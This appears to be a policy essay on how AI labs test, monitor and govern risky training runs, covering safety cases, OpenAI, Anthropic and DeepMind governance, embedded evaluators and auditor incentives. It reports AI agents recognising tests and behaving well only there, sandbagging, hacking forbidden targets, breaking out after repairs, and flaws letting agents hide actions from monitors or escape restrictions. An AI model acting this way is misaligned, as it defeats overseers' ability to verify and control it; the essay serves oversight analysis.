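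A deeper problem is that some models recognise when they are being tested. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of the 3,000 runs then show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, so the limit rises to about 1 in 100. The lab can't just discard the other 2,700, because the agent may not write down its suspicions, leaving the lab unable to tell which runs those are. If the agent recognised every test, the clean record would be no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI recommends that labs track how often models notice they are being tested and set a level at which further progress is blocked.

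OpenAI's own results need the same caution. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had made no attempt on the forbidden targets in its hacking tests, but it didn't say how many tests it had run. The failure rate could still have been as high as 3% if it ran 100 independent tests, or about 0.3% if it ran 1,000.

The lab can support a stronger safety claim by combining limited tests of the agent with evidence about containment. If the agent attempts an attack in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and the safeguards fail against fewer than 1 in 1,000 determined attempts, a harmful escape should happen in fewer than one in a million tasks. This estimate holds only if the safeguards were tested against a model that was really trying to escape, and if attacks in practice are no harder to stop than those in the tests.

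### Who has to prove what

A capability threshold lets a lab go ahead if tests don't show the dangerous ability, even if the lab hasn't shown that its model is safe. A safety case reverses the burden of proof by requiring the lab to justify the activity before starting it, which matters most when the evidence is unclear.

| What the tests show | Under a simple threshold | Under a safety case |
|---|---|---|
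| The model has the dangerous ability | The lab adds the required safeguards | The lab must show that its safeguards are sufficient |
| The model lacks the ability | The lab goes ahead | The lab can use this as evidence, but must address other dangers |
| The result is unclear | The lab usually goes ahead | The lab waits, or limits the activity until it can justify it |

Labs sometimes apply thresholds more strictly than this, as Anthropic did with ASL-3 and OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Treating a model as dangerous unless the lab can show otherwise puts the burden of proof back on the lab, at least for the ability the threshold covers.

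But thresholds apply only to dangers someone has listed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, including that it be measurable. OpenAI therefore left deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards on a list for further research. Either would be a serious problem for the coding agent's safety case even if nobody could measure it well.

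Thresholds take less work and time to apply than safety cases, and an outsider can check a numerical threshold more easily than a long argument. The two can also be combined, with a threshold determining which runs need a full safety case, so that a lab doesn't have to write one for a small experiment with a weak model. OpenAI's November proposal combines them this way by requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they could reliably monitor the model.

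### Cost, false assurance and immature science

A lab that follows this protocol pays for monitors, secure environments, red teams and idle chips, and rivals can avoid these costs by skipping it. This is a stronger reason to adopt common rules than to have none. The leading labs can tolerate considerable delays. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reported that the company made this decision independently of any security incident. The expense is harder to justify for small labs and weak models, which is why OpenAI's monitoring rule applies only from a given level of capability.

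Some people worry more about false assurance than about cost. A long document full of test results can persuade managers that a run is safe, especially if its writers want the run to go ahead. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi welcomed monitoring as an extra defence but rejected it as a medium- or long-term answer to models that keep trying to get around their restrictions. He wrote that "you are sitting on a time bomb" if you use each failure only to patch the immediate problem.

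OpenAI says it wants models so well aligned that they never trigger the safeguards. The lab in the example could build this goal into its safety case by claiming that the agent will attempt fewer than one attack in 100,000 tasks. If the monitors catch five in the first 100,000, the claim is probably false, even though the monitors stopped every attack. The lab should then halt the run and reconsider the agent's training. A safety case should state in advance which results would require this, and people who don't depend on the run's success should look for faults in the case.

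The science may also be too immature for a convincing safety case. Engineers can study how often an aircraft part fails and expect the next identical part to behave similarly. But a new AI model may have abilities that the last one lacked, including the ability to recognise a test, and nobody can yet read its intentions reliably. A precise probability in a safety case could therefore give a false impression of knowledge.

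Still, the lab has to decide whether to start the run, and leaving weak evidence unrecorded doesn't make that decision safer. When the lab knows less, it can train a smaller model, remove a tool or keep the agent offline, so that it needs to claim less about safety. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wasn't sure OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but thought that carrying them out fully would put the company "miles ahead" of current practice.

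For the most capable models, a lab may not be able to design a training run that is useful and can also be justified as safe. A strict requirement for a safety case would then force the lab to pause for an unknown length of time. People who think a lone pause mainly helps careless rivals will object, while those who fear the model itself will think the rule is working as intended.

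## Protocols for deciding and checking

A safety case is of little use unless someone can reject it when the lab's leaders want to go ahead. Outsiders also need a way to check whether staff followed the rules. At the leading labs, few people other than top executives have both a clear view of a project and the power to stop it.

### OpenAI's advisers and safety committee

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates usually makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members, so they could replace an adviser who objected too often.

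OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California made it part of the terms when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025. Its chair can observe the company's board meetings but can't be one of the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

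This amounts to a veto, but the committee can use it only if it hears about a danger in time. On-call staff decided on 27 June to let the hacking test continue, and part-time directors could hardly have decided that for them. The terms specifically mention halting releases, so the committee's authority over a training run is less clear.

Legal authority may not be enough either. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and he returned within five days. The board gave little explanation and did not claim that a model was dangerous, so staff might react differently to a safety warning. Still, a board that wants to stop a project against the chief executive's wishes needs enough employees to stay and work for it.

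### Anthropic's Trust and founders

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold another special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Neither special share pays anything. The Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and public investors can't outvote either group.

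*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The Trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* If the trustees thought a training run was too dangerous, they would have to persuade their directors to stop it, or replace those directors with people who would.

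Jay Kreps, one of the four directors chosen by the Trust, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. So for about five months the Trust's directors had no majority and could not have outvoted Amodei without another director's vote. During that time, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations.

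Under the new structure, the founders may also be able to stop the Trust from filling the fourth board seat, which gives it a majority. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of a Canadian news report, says that the Trust chooses only three directors freely. It nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee has to consent, and the founders will probably control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the committee.

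Each remaining founder has one vote on how to cast the founders' joint votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. While all seven remain, any four can decide how to cast 50.1% of the general vote. Popular AI reports that if a majority can't agree, those votes generally follow the proportions in which ordinary shareholders voted. A serious split among the founders over safety could therefore let investors decide the outcome.

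Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Employees have a special class of stock that carries votes only on certain matters. Many of them joined because they worry about AI, so they might refuse to help weaken the Trust. But many also own ordinary shares, which a long halt could make much less valuable.

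Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The Standard reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. Running a drug company is relevant experience because drugs must pass safety trials, but both members will depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to explain the technical risks.

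Directors voting on whether to halt training would also have to consider the company's financial commitments. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale. It could therefore pay what is due during a year-long halt, especially as customers would keep paying for existing models. But a halt of several years could leave it unable to pay the rest.

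The public hears little from the Trust. As of 7 October, the agreement that governs it was not public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress, ends with a two-page commentary from the Trust.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on internal committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council in 2025. The members of these councils understand the technology better than most outside directors would, but they work for the company whose product they might have to delay.

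Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind has no trust or nonprofit that controls board seats, so Google's executives could presumably overrule or reorganise the councils. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure after Google bought it in 2014. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report that year.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Most outside evaluators get access to a model and a limited time to test it. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it two versions of the model and the model's raw written reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

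An embedded evaluator works inside the lab, with continuing access to its models and staff. The evaluator can check things that tests of a finished model cannot reveal, such as whether staff monitor every training run or restart one too soon. For this to work, evaluators need to be able to choose what they examine, keep their access after finding something embarrassing, and publish what they find.

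METR and Redwood Research tried this kind of access at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to find out how much of the activity of OpenAI's own agents was monitored and whether an agent could get around the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher. The two could use internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

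METR's researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and a way that OpenAI's Codex coding agents might escape their restrictions and do anything the person running them was allowed to do. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds that two settings could switch off monitoring for new agents. The researchers estimated that the system could cover only 75% to 94% of the activity of internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models.

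Because of that gap, a monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous actions it sees will catch only 68% to 85% of the total, if dangerous actions are spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored activity. It will catch a smaller share if agents learn which activity nobody monitors and misbehave there.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October. They had examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it, so coverage may now be much better. But OpenAI's agents broke out again within two days of its repair in early July, and a failed attempt to exploit a flaw is much stronger evidence that it has been fixed than a company's assurance.

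OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. It is sensible to keep an unpatched flaw secret, but once it is fixed, readers should at least be able to learn whether the company removed technical details or an unwelcome conclusion. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future reviews.

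OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are better on this point, at least for Apollo. Under the terms described on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, on whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

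The other assessments are narrower. METR can set its own priorities when it examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but it had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models the company uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which is the check outsiders most need from an evaluator.

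Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, thought Altman's September pledge should have settled the question of access. He wrote that when he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements, he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" and nobody had a good answer. OpenAI says it has to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that the standards for such assessments aren't settled yet. AI companies also fear that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, which is a good reason for escorts and locked-down devices but doesn't explain why checking OpenAI's commitments is outside the scope.

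Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. METR's study of the company's acceleration appeared during Anthropic's share sale. The result was awkward for a company that calls for a slower pace, so it is a good sign that the study was published.

Evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill have reason to be gentle. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It stood by its conclusions but wanted clearer standards for what companies must disclose. A reader, citing one of the report's footnotes, commented that companies could leave the process silently at any time. If so, a lab could avoid a bad result by withdrawing, and the public might never know it had taken part. Announcing every participant at the start would prevent this.

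### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a field experiment on pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

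AI labs could similarly pay into a common fund. A standards body would use the fund to pay evaluators and would assign them to labs at random, and a second team could repeat some of the tests. Checking evaluators' work this way would be harder than in Gujarat, because pollution is fairly easy to measure twice, while two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is misaligned. But a second team could at least check simple facts, such as what share of training runs the monitors covered. There may also be too few qualified evaluators to assign at random, a problem Karnofsky raised about outside review in general.

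Refusing payment doesn't fully solve the problem. METR has long declined AI companies' money for its evaluations, but it relies on them for free use of their models. Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. An auditor that hopes to be bought has a reason not to annoy the buyer, so a contract could bar an AI company from buying its auditor for some years after an audit.

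### Protecting staff who report dangers

Employees are at the lab every day, so they often learn of a danger before any evaluator does. California's SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

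California's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who discovers a danger may have to rely on more general laws. The protection also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell. Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, would have needed some other legal protection for those conversations.

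OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has a related gap, because Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is valuable, but an employee who is the only witness to a bad decision can't count on Apollo to make it public. A lab could fix much of this by giving staff a written list of the evaluators they can speak to and the subjects they can discuss, and by promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it. Korbak has asked for much the same thing.

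### What experts recommended in 2023

Few of these protocols are new or were ever very controversial among specialists. In spring 2023, before any lab had published a safety framework, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AGI labs, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what the labs should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement, according to *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*.

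Five measures had the support of 98% of respondents: risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, restrictions on how people may use a model, and red teaming. On average, respondents from the labs agreed with the statements more strongly than those from universities or civil society.

The survey is a useful historical record but can't show which measures work. The researchers chose whom to invite, and someone can easily agree that a lab should obtain an audit without saying how much delay would be acceptable or who should pay. In 2024, Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts the more practical question of which of 27 measures would be effective and technically feasible for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Outside audits and risk assessments before release again did well, as did reporting incidents and sharing security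 information. Neither survey covered a lab's incentive to abandon a measure it had endorsed.

### If the lab changes

A protocol is most valuable when a lab's leaders would rather not follow it. That might happen if the lab gets a new owner, falls behind a rival or loses its senior safety staff. The table gives rough estimates of how quickly each protocol could disappear.

| Protocol | Who could remove it | How fast | Would outsiders know? |
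|---|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds and conditions for stopping | The lab's executives or board | Days | Yes, because California requires publication within 30 days |
| Monitoring and stop rules for training | Executives or research managers | Hours | Probably not, unless staff or evaluators told them |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leaders | Days | Only if the published framework changed |
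| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board, after notifying the attorneys general | Weeks or months | The attorneys general would |
| Anthropic's Trust | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Probably months | Yes, because a listed company must disclose such a change |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Google's executives | Days | Perhaps not until the next version of the framework |
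| Embedded evaluators | The lab, by not renewing the contract | Weeks to months | Usually, if the evaluators may say so |
| Legal protection for whistleblowers | Legislators or courts | Months or years | Yes |

Both OpenAI and Anthropic are fairly well protected against a new owner. Someone who bought most of OpenAI's shares would still face directors chosen by the nonprofit. At Anthropic, a buyer would have to win over both the founders and the Trust. The Standard reports that even if the Trust's share reached someone who didn't care about the mission, the directors would still have to follow the rules on public benefit. But they would decide how much weight to give public benefit, so that protection depends on who the directors are. Once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which should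 make it harder to replace the directors all at once.

Falling behind a rival is more dangerous, because it gives the people who wrote the rules a reason to loosen them. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its competitor clause, but it could shorten a test or leave some runs unmonitored without telling anyone. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will pace itself only if the rest of the industry does too. Outsiders would struggle to tell if Amodei broke his promise, because only he and his colleagues can say when they are confident enough.

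A protocol can weaken when safety leaders leave, even if its wording stays the same. A committee can keep its name and powers after its most sceptical members leave, but replacements chosen by the chief executive may accept arguments that their predecessors would have rejected. Outsiders usually hear about the departures, but they can't see the change in standards. Evaluators embedded in the lab could see it if their contracts ran for several years and the lab had to explain publicly why it ended one early. One of OpenAI's first agreements with such evaluators lasts only six weeks.
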